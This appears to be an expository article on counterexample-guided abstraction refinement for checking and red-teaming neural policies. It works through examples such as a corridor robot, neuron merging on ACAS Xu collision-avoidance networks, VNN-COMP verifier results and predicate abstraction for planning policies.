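# Abstraction refinement as a method for red-teaming learned policies

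## How abstraction refinement works and what it was built for

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method for checking whether a large system can fail. A program builds a simplified version of the system, searches that version for failures, and tests each one on the real system. If the real system cannot fail in that way, the program corrects the simplification and searches again. Computer scientists developed the method around 2000 for chip designs and software. Researchers have since tried to apply it to neural networks that steer aircraft, control robots or operate software tools.

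Such a network is a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A thermostat has a very simple policy, which is to turn on the heat below 19 degrees. A learned policy is produced by training and is usually a neural network, so its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can check it by reading them. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for situations in which a system behaves unacceptably. The simplest way to red-team a policy is to run it from many starting points and watch what happens. Each run from a start state to an end is called a rollout. One rollout that ends in a crash proves that the policy can crash, but even after a thousand that end well, the next could still crash.

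Someone has to define failure before the search begins. Most work on CEGAR concerns safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, for instance that two aircraft never collide. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011), a retrospective on a Microsoft tool for checking programs, defines a safety property as one whose violations always show up in a finite run. This suits red-teaming, because whoever finds a failure can hand over the run. "The lift eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because no finite wait can disprove it.

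### The state explosion problem

One way to prove a safety property is to check every state the system can reach. A model checker, a program that decides whether a finite model can reach a forbidden state, does roughly this. But each added variable multiplies the number of states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) gives a toy program with two variables of four values each and a third of two values, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. The same researchers also analyzed a Fujitsu multimedia chip with about 500 latches. If each latch stores one bit, the chip has up to 2^500 states, a 151-digit number.

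This growth is the state explosion problem. Compact encodings, which represent whole sets of states by one formula, had already let model checkers handle more than 10^120 states on some designs, but their performance was hard to predict, and two checkers that used them failed on the Fujitsu chip. For a learned policy, the concrete system to check is the real policy together with the real environment it acts in. Positions and speeds in that environment are often real numbers, which makes the number of states infinite.

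An abstraction is a simpler stand-in for all or part of the concrete system, and it takes less computation to search. In the classical method, each abstract state is a group of concrete states that the search treats as one.

### The loop

Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg, Somesh Jha, Yuan Lu and Helmut Veith first described the loop under that name in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), and their 2003 article gives the full theory. They count three steps, treating the search for a failure and the check of that failure as one. Counting four is clearer, because the check needs the concrete system and the search does not.

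1. Build a first abstraction. Clarke and colleagues read it off the program text. Two states go into the same group if neither the conditions in the program nor those in the property tell them apart.
2. Search the abstraction. A model checker looks for a path from a starting group to a forbidden one. If there is none, the system is safe and the loop ends. If there is one, it is a candidate failure, which verification researchers call an abstract counterexample.
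3. Check the candidate on the concrete system. If the system can really follow the path, the user has a genuine failure and the loop ends.
4. Refine. If the system cannot follow the path, the candidate is a spurious failure. The program splits a group so that this path disappears, and returns to the search.

Suppose a program has two variables, x and y, which can each be 0, 1 or 2, and its conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The first step reduces the nine possible pairs of values to five groups. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same group because every condition has the same truth value for both. A trained network has weights instead of readable conditions, so anyone applying the loop to it must find the first groups in some other way.

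Counterexamples had been used to correct models before. Clarke and colleagues credit Robert Kurshan's "localization reduction" of 1994, which began with a few components of a system and let all other variables take any value. When a counterexample proved spurious, the method brought more variables back in. Kurshan's method included each variable fully or not at all, whereas the later loop can keep part of the information about a variable, so the abstract model stays smaller. On the Fujitsu chip, the new program abstracted 144 of about 350 variables and found a subtle design error after three refinements.

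The best-known success came with device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to disks, printers and network cards. Microsoft's checker, built on SLAM, found 270 real bugs in 140 Windows drivers that all the company's other tools had already checked. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, the company no longer supports the checker, and CodeQL is now its main analyser for drivers. Drivers remain a standard test for the field. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists Linux drivers among the categories of the yearly software verification competition.

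### Why "safe" carries over and "unsafe" does not

Ending the loop at the second step, without ever looking at the concrete system, needs a justification. It comes from the way the abstraction treats transitions. Let S be the set of concrete states. Write R(s, t) if the system can move from state s to state t in one step, and let h(s) be the group that contains s. A group is a starting group if at least one of its members is a starting state. The abstraction has a transition from group a to group b exactly when

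there are states s and t in S with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and R(s, t).

A single real move from a state in group a to a state in group b is enough for the abstraction to include a move from a to b, even if a million other states in a have no move into b. Clarke and colleagues call this existential abstraction. It yields an over-approximation, an abstraction that contains every behaviour of the concrete system and possibly others.

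If the concrete system can fail, some run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ begins in a starting state and ends in a forbidden one. Replacing each state sᵢ with its group h(sᵢ) gives a failing path in the abstraction. The path begins in a starting group, and each step from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁) is an abstract transition by definition, because the concrete system can move from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. The path ends in a forbidden group, provided that any group containing a forbidden state counts as forbidden. So if the abstraction has no failing path, the concrete system has no failing run. Clarke and colleagues don't need the rule about forbidden groups because they never put forbidden and permitted states in the same group.

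Not every abstract path corresponds to a real one, because an abstract path only requires a real move behind each single step. The path may enter a group through one state and leave it through another, even if the system cannot get from the first to the second. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are grouped as "go", the move from green to yellow becomes a transition from "go" to itself. The abstract light can then stay on "go" forever, although the real light always returns to red.

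This one-sided error does not make the final verdict wrong, because the third step tests each candidate on the concrete system. The loop is sound, meaning that an answer of "safe" or "unsafe" is always correct, but this depends on the abstraction being an over-approximation. Ordinary testing has the opposite bias. A set of rollouts contains only real behaviour, so any failure in it is real, but finding no failures proves little. Many models of neural policies have neither guarantee. Such a model is a surrogate, an abstraction that imitates the concrete system without any assurance of containing all its behaviours. Besides spurious failures, it can have missed failures, which are failures of the concrete system that the abstraction does not contain. The loop has no step for discovering missed failures, because it checks only the failures that the search finds.

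### A robot near the stairs

A robot moves along a corridor of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, with open stairs at 7. It starts at 0 or 1. Its policy moves it one cell right from cells 0 through 3 and from 6, and one cell left from 4 and 5. The safety property is that the robot never reaches 7. With so few cells, it is easy to see that the property holds, because the robot walks to 4, steps back to 3, and keeps moving between the two. An abstraction should make it possible to show this without tracking every cell.

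Take three groups: {0–3}, {4–6} and {7}. The definition above gives these transitions out of the first two:

| Abstract transition | A real move behind it |
|---|---|
| {0–3} to {0–3} | 0 to 1 |
| {0–3} to {4–6} | 3 to 4 |
| {4–6} to {0–3} | 4 to 3 |
| {4–6} to {4–6} | 5 to 4 |
| {4–6} to {7} | 6 to 7 |

The abstract robot can fall. One path to the stairs is {0–3}, {0–3}, {0–3}, {4–6}, {7}, and this is the candidate failure.

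The program checks the path by following it on the concrete system. At each step it keeps only the cells that the robot could have reached and that lie in the group the path requires. It starts with cells 0 and 1. After one move the robot is at 1 or 2, and after two moves at 2 or 3. The third move leads to 3 or 4, but the path now requires the middle group, so only 4 remains. From 4 the robot moves to 3, but the path requires 7, so no cell is left and the fall is spurious.

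The path breaks in the middle group. Clarke and colleagues sort the states in such a group into three kinds. Cell 4 is a dead-end state because the robot gets there along the path but cannot go on to the stairs. Cell 6 is a bad state because it leads to the stairs, but the robot never arrives in it. Cell 5 is irrelevant because the robot neither arrives there along the path nor steps from there onto the stairs. A refinement makes the abstraction more precise to remove a spurious failure. Here it must put cells 4 and 6 into different groups, and cell 5 can go with either.

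Splitting off {6} gives the groups {0–3}, {4, 5}, {6} and {7}. The only way to the stairs now leads through {6}, and no cell has a move into 6. The model checker finds no path to {7}, so the concrete robot is safe. Because the abstract search started from the whole group {0–3}, the proof also shows that the robot is safe if it starts at 2 or 3.

How the loop proceeds depends on which candidate the model checker returns. The shortest path is {0–3}, {4–6}, {7}, and it fails the check at once because the robot cannot reach the middle group from 0 or 1 in a single move. The break is then in {0–3}, with 0 and 1 as dead ends and 3 as the bad state. If the program keeps taking the shortest path, it first splits {0, 1} from {2, 3}, then 2 from 3, and gets to the middle group only in the third round. It still proves the robot safe, but it needs six groups for eight cells, so the result is barely simpler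 than the original. Tian and Duan (2011), in *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking*, define the check so that the system may make several moves inside one group. Under their definition, the shortest path breaks in the middle group in the first round.

Clarke and colleagues would prefer the refinement that adds the fewest groups, because it keeps the abstraction small. They prove that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their program instead uses a quick rule that puts the irrelevant states with the bad ones. For the robot, this gives {4} and {5, 6}, which also proves safety.

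### Describing groups by predicates

Nobody can list the members of a group when there are 10^150 states, let alone infinitely many. Graf and Saidi (1997), in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, proposed describing groups by predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as x ≤ 3. States that satisfy the same predicates belong to the same group. If x is the robot's cell, the predicates x ≤ 3 and x = 7 produce the three groups in the example. With k predicates there are up to 2^k groups, as Rümmer (2026) explains in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, so a long list of predicates brings the explosion back. But predicates save a program from going through the states one by one. To find out whether a transition exists between two groups, it calls an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution.

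Refinement then means adding a predicate. The SLAM retrospective gives an example from driver code, in which a program must acquire a lock before releasing it. The code acquires the lock if x > 0 and, further down, releases it if x > 0. The first abstraction records only whether the lock is held, so it allows either branch at both places, and the search finds a run that skips the acquire but performs the release. That run is impossible, because x would have to be both positive and not positive. SLAM adds the predicate x > 0, taken from this contradiction, and the next search proves the code correct.

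Rümmer describes Craig interpolation, a systematic way to extract such predicates. A solver uses the proof that a path is impossible to derive one statement for each point on the path. Each statement follows from the moves up to that point and is strong enough to rule out the failure at the end. For the robot, x ≤ 5 would work at every point because it holds at the start, every move preserves it, and it contradicts x = 7. This one predicate gives the groups {0–5} and {6, 7}, which are enough to prove safety.

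This technique suited Windows drivers. According to the retrospective, most of the rules that drivers must obey concern the order in which a program does things, so each rule needs only a few predicates about the data. It is much less clear whether a few predicates can also capture what matters about a neural network.

### Questions to put to each case

Attempts to use the loop on learned policies differ considerably, and some run only part of it. They can be compared by asking the same questions about each.

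- What is simplified? It may be the network, the environment, the states of both together, or the set of situations to test.
- Does the simplification keep all real behaviour? Only then does a clean search prove the policy safe. With a surrogate it is evidence of some strength, and the strength has to come from somewhere else.
- How does the method find candidate failures, and how does it check them? For the robot the check was a few lines of arithmetic. For a physical robot or a language model it may take an expensive simulation or someone's judgement, and the same test may come out differently the second time.
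- What does a spurious failure change? In CEGAR it changes the abstraction, at the place where the path broke. A method that merely discards false alarms can go on producing the same ones.
- When does the search end? In a finite system the program can split groups only until each holds a single state, so the loop must stop. Real-valued inputs or free text give no such limit, and there the search may end simply because the budget has run out.

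## Shrinking the network: aircraft collision avoidance

A trained network has no readable conditions for a program to use, but the program can group the network's neurons instead. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds a complete refinement loop on this idea. Its abstraction is a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's, and each refinement makes the smaller network slightly larger and more accurate.

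They tried the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers that describe where the other aircraft is and how both are moving. It then scores five pieces of advice: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict". The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. A hidden neuron multiplies each value it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

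A verification query consists of a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output. The verifier checks whether any input in the range produces a forbidden output, such as advice to turn when the other aircraft is far away. Elboher and colleagues put every query into the form "can the single output y exceed the limit c?", which usually takes only a few extra neurons. To check whether output y₂ can exceed y₁ or y₃, they add one neuron for ReLU(y₂ − y₁), another for ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and an output that sums the two. The sum is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds at least one of the other outputs. Answering such queries is NP-complete even for simple networks, and exact methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows, so a smaller network is desirable.

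### Merging neurons

Since a failure now means a high output, a network N′ over-approximates the original N if N′(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. If N′ never exceeds c, neither does N.

To build such a network, the program must determine whether raising each neuron's value raises or lowers the output. Elboher and colleagues call the first kind of neuron "inc" and the second "dec". Many neurons are neither. Suppose a neuron has three outgoing connections, with weight 2 to an inc neuron, weight 4 to a dec neuron and weight −1 to another inc neuron. Raising its value raises the output through the first connection and lowers it through the other two. The program therefore replaces the neuron with copies that all receive the same inputs, and divides the outgoing connections among them so that each copy is either inc or dec. It does this layer by layer, starting from the output. The network still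 computes exactly the same function.

Elboher and colleagues also want all outgoing weights of a neuron to have the same sign. The neuron in the example then needs three copies, and others may need four, so an ACAS Xu network grows from 300 hidden neurons to as many as 1,200 before shrinking begins.

The program can now merge two neurons of the same type in the same layer. If both are inc, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection. Its value is then at least as high as either original's, because the incoming values have passed through a ReLU and can't be negative. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original ones, so the next layer receives what it would if both originals had risen to the merged value. Raising an inc neuron can only raise the output. For two dec neurons, the program takes the smaller incoming weights, which lowers the merged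 value and so also can only raise the output. Since there are four types of neuron, repeated merging can shrink every hidden layer to four neurons or fewer.

### A false alarm and its repair

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output, and all biases are zero. The query is whether the output can exceed 800 when x is between 20 and 21.

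| | Weights in | Weights out | Output at x = 20 | Output at x = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 680 | 714 |
| After the merge | 10 | 7 | 1,400 | 1,470 |

Both hidden neurons are inc, so the merged neuron gets the incoming weight max(10, 1) = 10 and the outgoing weight 3 + 4 = 7. A solver searching the merged network may return x = 20, where the output is 1,400. The original network gives 3 × 200 + 4 × 20 = 680 for the same input, so the failure is spurious. The error comes from the second neuron, which has the value 20 in the original but counts as 200 after the merge. Splitting the merged neuron restores the old weights, and the solver then proves that the output stays below 800.

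With only two neurons, the split undoes the whole abstraction. In a larger network, the program has to choose which neuron to take out of a group, and Elboher and colleagues use the spurious input to rank the candidates. They run the original and abstract networks on that input and compare each original neuron's value with that of the merged neuron that replaced it. The neuron's score is the difference between these values multiplied by the largest difference in an incoming weight.

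In the paper's example, three inc neurons have the incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), and the merged neuron has (4, −1). On the spurious input (1, 0), the three neurons' values are 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron's value is 4. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third. Refinement removes the first neuron from the group and keeps the other two merged.

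This repair is less precise than the one in the corridor example, where the broken path determined which cells had to be separate. Here one split may not remove the false alarm, in which case the program must split again. At worst it ends up with the original network, so the loop terminates as long as each solver call does.

### With and without abstraction

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, for the search step, and compared the loop with running Marabou directly on the original networks. Each query had a 20-hour limit. The first set of queries covered two properties for each of the 45 networks. The second contained 900 robustness queries, 20 for each network. A robustness query takes an input for which one piece of advice clearly wins and checks whether changing each input value by at most 0.1 can put another piece of advice ahead.

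| Query set | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with abstraction | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 property queries | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

The medians cover only queries that both methods solved. On the hard queries in the first row, abstraction cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. The second row is less favourable to abstraction than its median, which leaves out 88 queries that Marabou solved alone but the loop failed to finish. Marabou alone could solve nearly all of the queries in that row. Abstraction helps when direct search is very slow, but when direct search is quick, a long series of refinements can take more time than it saves.

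In the first set, the abstract networks that settled a query were larger on average than the original, with 385 neurons against 310 (counting inputs and outputs), because the copying step had made them much larger at the start. They were still easier to search, presumably because many neurons remained merged. In the robustness set, the abstract networks averaged 104 neurons.

### Removing neurons and raising the limit

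Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, first improved the copying step. They showed that the sign of the outgoing weights does not matter as long as each copy is inc or dec. Their example neuron, with weights 2, 4 and −1, then needs two copies instead of three, and no network more than doubles in size.

They added a second way to shrink the network, which they call freezing. The program computes an upper bound on an inc neuron's value over the input range and replaces the neuron with that constant. For a dec neuron, it uses a lower bound. It can then add the constant's contribution to the biases in the next layer and delete the neuron. Freezing is sometimes much more accurate than merging. In one of their examples, the true output is 5, merging two neurons raises it to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7. At each step, the program estimates which operation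 loses less accuracy.

In exchange, refinement has to undo the steps in a restricted order, because merging pairs of neurons in two neighbouring layers gives different networks depending on which pair is merged first. The program records which steps depend on which and reverses only those that no remaining step depends on, until the spurious input no longer fails.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four perturbation sizes, with Marabou as the solver and a one-hour limit. At the smallest size, 0.01, the new method verified 888 queries, and two versions of the older loop verified 892 and 884. At 0.04, the new method verified 886, while the older versions verified 327 and 233. On average, the older versions took 12.6 to 27.6 times as long. Compared with the original network, their final networks had well over twice as many hidden neurons, while the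 new method's were 10 to 30 per cent smaller.

Of the two older versions, one starts by merging as much as possible, and the other stops merging as soon as the smaller network fails on any of a set of sample inputs. Elboher and colleagues found that merging as much as possible was almost always faster. In the newer experiments, stopping early was faster on average and verified more queries at every perturbation size, so the best starting point evidently depends on the queries or the set-up.

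The comparison with Marabou alone used image classifiers instead of ACAS Xu and showed a similar pattern. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the new method verified 20 of 25 queries at the largest perturbation, while Marabou alone verified 7. At the smallest perturbation, both verified all 25, and Marabou alone was faster.

Cohen and colleagues kept the original merging and changed the limit c. If the merged network's output is always at least d higher than the original's, the search can use the limit c + d, and fewer spurious inputs will exceed it. To find a safe value of d, they compute a lower bound L′ on the merged network's output and an upper bound U on the original's, both over the whole input range, and set

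d = max(0, L′ − U).

In the worked example, L′ is 1,400 and U is 714, so d is 686 and the new limit is 1,486. The merged network's output never exceeds 1,470, so the first search proves the property and no split is needed.

But U = 714 is already below the old limit of 800, which proves the original network safe without a merged network. The same is true whenever d is positive and the search proves N′(x) ≤ c + L′ − U for all inputs in the range. N′(x) is at least L′, so U ≤ c. The bound on the original network is therefore enough to prove anything that a raised limit can prove. The raised limit can still screen out spurious inputs when the original network has a failure.

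The experiments fit this calculation. On ACAS Xu robustness queries with a two-hour limit, the new method finished 851 and the older loop 397. With the crudest bounds, the new method also finished only 397, but it improved when Cohen and colleagues switched to tighter ones. Over all their benchmarks, which included three digit-recognition networks, the new method finished 2,674 queries and the older loop 1,618. However, the new method finished fewer queries on one digit network, and among the ACAS Xu queries that both finished, the older loop was faster on 272 and the new method on 115.

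### The leading verifiers

Computing bounds turned out to be more successful. In bound propagation, a verifier takes the whole range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the limits on each neuron's value. In the worked example, inputs from 20 to 21 give 200 to 210 for the first neuron and 20 to 21 for the second, so the output lies between 680 and 714. On deep networks, these limits become too loose to prove anything. The verifier then splits the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by treating one ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other, and calculates tighter limits for each half. This is called branch and bound.

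Like CEGAR, branch and bound begins with a coarse over-approximation and makes it more precise where necessary. But a branch-and-bound verifier can decide where to cut without a spurious failure, usually by estimating which cut would tighten the limits most. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether a spurious failure gives better guidance. Their verifier keeps all neurons but approximates the ReLUs, and can treat selected ones exactly. The existing version selects them by the size of the approximation error, recalculated at each layer, and it proved all nine ACAS Xu queries in the test. Two new versions ranked neurons using a spurious or nearly spurious input, and each proved only four of the nine in all ten runs. Demarchi and Guidotti suspect that a ranking computed once cannot account for how errors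 change after refinement in earlier layers. Their versions refined only once, so the test provides little evidence about a full CEGAR loop, but it does not support the idea that counterexamples are the best guide.

In the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, the bound-propagation tool α,β-CROWN came first among seven ranked tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and first among thirteen in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, finished close behind. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics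 processors with branch and bound. Marabou is in neither ranking, and none of the thirteen teams in 2026 describes merging neurons as part of its method.

Refinement in a broader sense is still in use. NNV, which came fifth in 2026, first samples inputs to look for a failure, then tries a coarse over-approximation, then a finer one, and finally an exact analysis if there is time. The competition also still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds for each, compared with the 20 hours that Elboher and colleagues allowed.

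Merging could still be useful, since it can work with any exact verifier. But the three merging papers report gains only over Marabou and, in one of them, another exact solver called Planet. It would take a test to show whether merging improves a tool like α,β-CROWN by the same factors.

Network size still limits every method. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million, but the two vision transformers, which are closest in architecture to a language model, had only two and three layers. The text benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which sort sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of numbers. Verifying a whole language model is far outside this range.

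### One decision at a time

The main attraction of these methods for red-teaming is that candidate failures are easy to check. The solver returns a specific input, which for ACAS Xu is five numbers. One forward pass through the original network shows whether the failure is real, without a simulator or human judgement.

The only doubtful cases come from rounding, because two programs may compute slightly different outputs for the same input. VNN-COMP 2026 therefore ran every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the forbidden region by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Programming errors are a more serious threat to soundness. The organizers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN.

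Each query concerns a single decision, which limits the approach. Two aircraft collide after a series of manoeuvres, and both keep moving between one piece of advice and the next. In ACAS Xu, the previous advice also helps determine which of the 45 networks gives the next. "The aircraft never collide" is therefore not a query about any one network, and someone has to replace it with rules for single moments, such as "never report clear of conflict when the other aircraft is directly ahead". A network may break such a rule only in a situation that no flight ever reaches, or the next piece of advice may correct the mistake. A network may also satisfy every rule and still give advice that leads to a collision.

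One benchmark in the competition, cersyve, partly avoids this limit by building the equations of motion into the network. A verifier then checks whether a single step can lead out of a set of safe states. If it cannot, no sequence of steps can either. Someone must first supply the equations and a suitable set. The benchmark's nine control tasks have two to six state variables each.

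## Grouping the states: neural policies in planning problems

Most accidents involve more than one decision. A research group at Saarland University has applied the whole refinement loop to sequences of decisions by a neural policy. Their method leaves the network unchanged and groups states, as Clarke and colleagues did for chips. Of the attempts to apply refinement to learned policies, it is the closest to the original loop.

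The policies come from planning, the branch of AI that deals with choosing actions to get from a start to a goal. A planning problem has variables, such as the position of a truck, and actions. Each action has a condition for when it can be taken and a rule for how it changes the variables. In this work, every variable is an integer between fixed limits, and the conditions and rules are linear, such as x ≤ y or "x becomes x − 1". A neural network takes the variables as input and scores each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. The user specifies which states are starting states and which are unsafe.

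### Only the moves the policy makes

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced the abstraction on which the method rests. Predicates sort the states into groups as before, and only the rule for transitions is new. Write R_l(s, t) if action l can take the environment from state s to state t, and π(s) for the action that the policy picks in s. The abstraction has a transition from group a to group b under action l exactly when

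there are states s in a and t in b with R_l(s, t) and π(s) = l.

The last condition excludes much of what this particular policy would never do, while keeping every run of the policy. Without it, the abstraction would contain everything that any policy could do in the environment. The abstraction still over-approximates the policy and environment together, so a search that finds no path to an unsafe state proves the policy safe. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy predicate abstraction.

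A solver decides whether each transition between groups exists. Suppose a robot has a position x and a battery charge b. To check whether the action "right" can take the robot from the group x ≤ 5 to the group x = 6, the solver looks for values of x and b such that x ≤ 5, x + 1 = 6 and the network scores "right" above every other action. The formula given to the solver has to describe every neuron, but only once, because it concerns a single decision.

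Bounded model checking, an alternative, searches for a whole failing run of n steps at once, so its formula needs a copy of the network for every step. In the 2022 experiments, it was given 12 hours for each policy and got no further than runs of six steps on problems with six or eight blocks to stack. On a sliding puzzle with the largest network, it couldn't finish checking runs of one step. Running the policy from every starting state used up the 4 GB of memory on every problem except a small car race.

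The abstraction needs many solver calls, and even single calls to a general SMT solver took too long because each ReLU adds a case distinction. Marabou, the network verifier that Elboher and colleagues used, is much faster but works with real numbers instead of integers. The program therefore uses Marabou to look for any solution, including fractional ones. If there is none, there is no integer solution either, and the transition does not exist. If Marabou returns x = 2.5, the program runs Marabou again with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3, and continues this way until it finds an integer solution or rules them all out.

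In 2022 a person still had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* by deriving the predicates from spurious failures.

### Environment-caused and policy-caused false alarms

With a policy, a candidate failure can be spurious for two reasons. It is environment-caused if the environment does not allow the moves, and policy-caused if the environment allows them but the policy picks a different action at some step.

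A variation on the robot near the stairs has both. The corridor is the same, with the stairs at cell 7. The robot now has a battery charge between 0 and 9, and each move left or right uses one unit. The robot starts in cell 5 with charge 8, written (5, 8). The policy moves right in cells 0 to 5. In cell 6 it moves left if the charge is above 3, and right otherwise.

The loop starts without any predicates, so all states are in one group. The first round adds the unsafe condition, x = 7, which gives two groups. Suppose the search then returns the shortest candidate, a single move right from the starting group onto the stairs. The program first checks this candidate against the environment alone. From (5, 8), one move right leads to cell 6, so the candidate is environment-caused.

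To repair the abstraction, the program computes the weakest precondition, which is what must be true before the move for the robot to be at 7 afterwards. The move replaces x by x + 1, so the condition is x + 1 = 7, or x = 6. For a longer candidate, the program computes a weakest precondition for each earlier step and adds them to the abstraction, so that it can track the condition along the path.

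The next candidate is "right, right". The environment allows it, because the robot can go from (5, 8) to (6, 7) to (7, 6). The program then runs the network on the states along this path. The policy moves right at (5, 8) but left at (6, 7), so this candidate is policy-caused.

The abstract path existed because the solver had found another state in the group x = 6 where the policy does move right. Vinzent and colleagues call such a state a witness. Suppose it is (6, 3). The best new predicate would describe exactly where the network switches from moving left to moving right, but they leave computing that boundary to future work and offer two approximations.

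Witness splitting compares the state s that the robot reached with the witness w, one variable at a time. If s has the smaller value of a variable v, the program adds the predicate v < w(v), and if s has the larger value, it adds v > w(v). Here both states have x = 6, so the program adds no predicate for x. The charge b is 7 in s and 3 in w, so it adds b > 3.

Concretization exclusion ignores the witness and separates s from all other states. For every variable v it adds v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1. For (6, 7) these are x ≤ 5, x ≥ 7, b ≤ 6 and b ≥ 8. Only (6, 7) satisfies none of them.

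Either way, the program also adds the weakest preconditions for earlier steps. A move uses one unit, so b > 3 after the move becomes b > 4 before it. With these two predicates from witness splitting, the abstraction records that the robot starts with more than 4 units and therefore arrives in cell 6 with more than 3. The policy never moves right in such a state, so the abstraction no longer allows "right, right". Concretization exclusion also removes this candidate, but only because there is a single starting state. With a thousand starting states, the same candidate could come back for many of the others.

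The result of witness splitting depends on which witness the solver returns. If it had returned (6, 2), the new predicates would have been b > 2 and b > 3. The policy also moves right at (6, 3), where b > 2 holds, so "right, right" would have remained for another round.

The policy in this example is unsafe. The robot goes back and forth between cells 5 and 6 while its charge runs down. On the fifth move it arrives in cell 6 with 3 units left, and on the sixth it steps onto the stairs. The refinement loop ends when the search returns "right, left, right, left, right, right", because the policy actually chooses these moves. A verifier that checks single decisions could have shown that the network moves right at (6, 3), but not that the robot ever reaches that state.

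The check can miss a real failure because the program tests only one concrete run for each candidate, and the failure may be real from another state in the starting group. Testing all the starting states at once would again require a formula with a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues instead treat the candidate as spurious and refine the abstraction. They prove that the loop still ends with the right answer after finitely many rounds.

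### Results on 27 policies

The 2023 experiments covered three planning problems. In Blocksworld, the policy restacks blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many of them are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides numbered tiles, and certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge and must not be overloaded while crossing. The starting condition only partly fixes the arrangement, so each problem has many starting states. Moving a block or tile can fail, and the verifier checks every possible outcome, however unlikely.

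Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons and learned by deep Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the network predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training rewarded reaching goals and penalized unsafe states. The verifier had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each policy.

| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
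| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

With witness splitting, the quickest proof took 9 seconds and the slowest almost 12 hours. Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, but failed on three that witness splitting solved. The order of the search mattered more than the choice between these two methods. The program looks first at groups whose predicates have nearly the same truth values as the unsafe states. Without this rule, it solved seven fewer policies.

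For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the same policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its methods. Five of the six can in principle prove safety, but none proved any policy safe. Two of these five use CEGAR with predicates and treat the network as one more condition in the program. Together they found one failure and finished nothing else. The CEGAR loop evidently needs a solver and a repair step designed for networks.

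nuXmv did much better at finding failures. At least one of its methods found each of the six. On the three unsafe policies for Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, its best method was 10 to 22 times as fast as the new loop. In Transport the new loop was 11 to 189 times as fast as nuXmv's best method. All six failures were short, between one and four moves from a starting state, which suits methods that search for runs of a fixed length.

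In the Blocksworld and 8-puzzle cases that the loop solved, about three rounds in ten dealt with a false alarm caused by the policy. Most rounds went into learning how the environment works, since the loop starts from nothing. In Transport, 25 of the 29 rounds dealt with false alarms caused by the policy. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the program was trying one starting state after another until it found one from which the failure was real.

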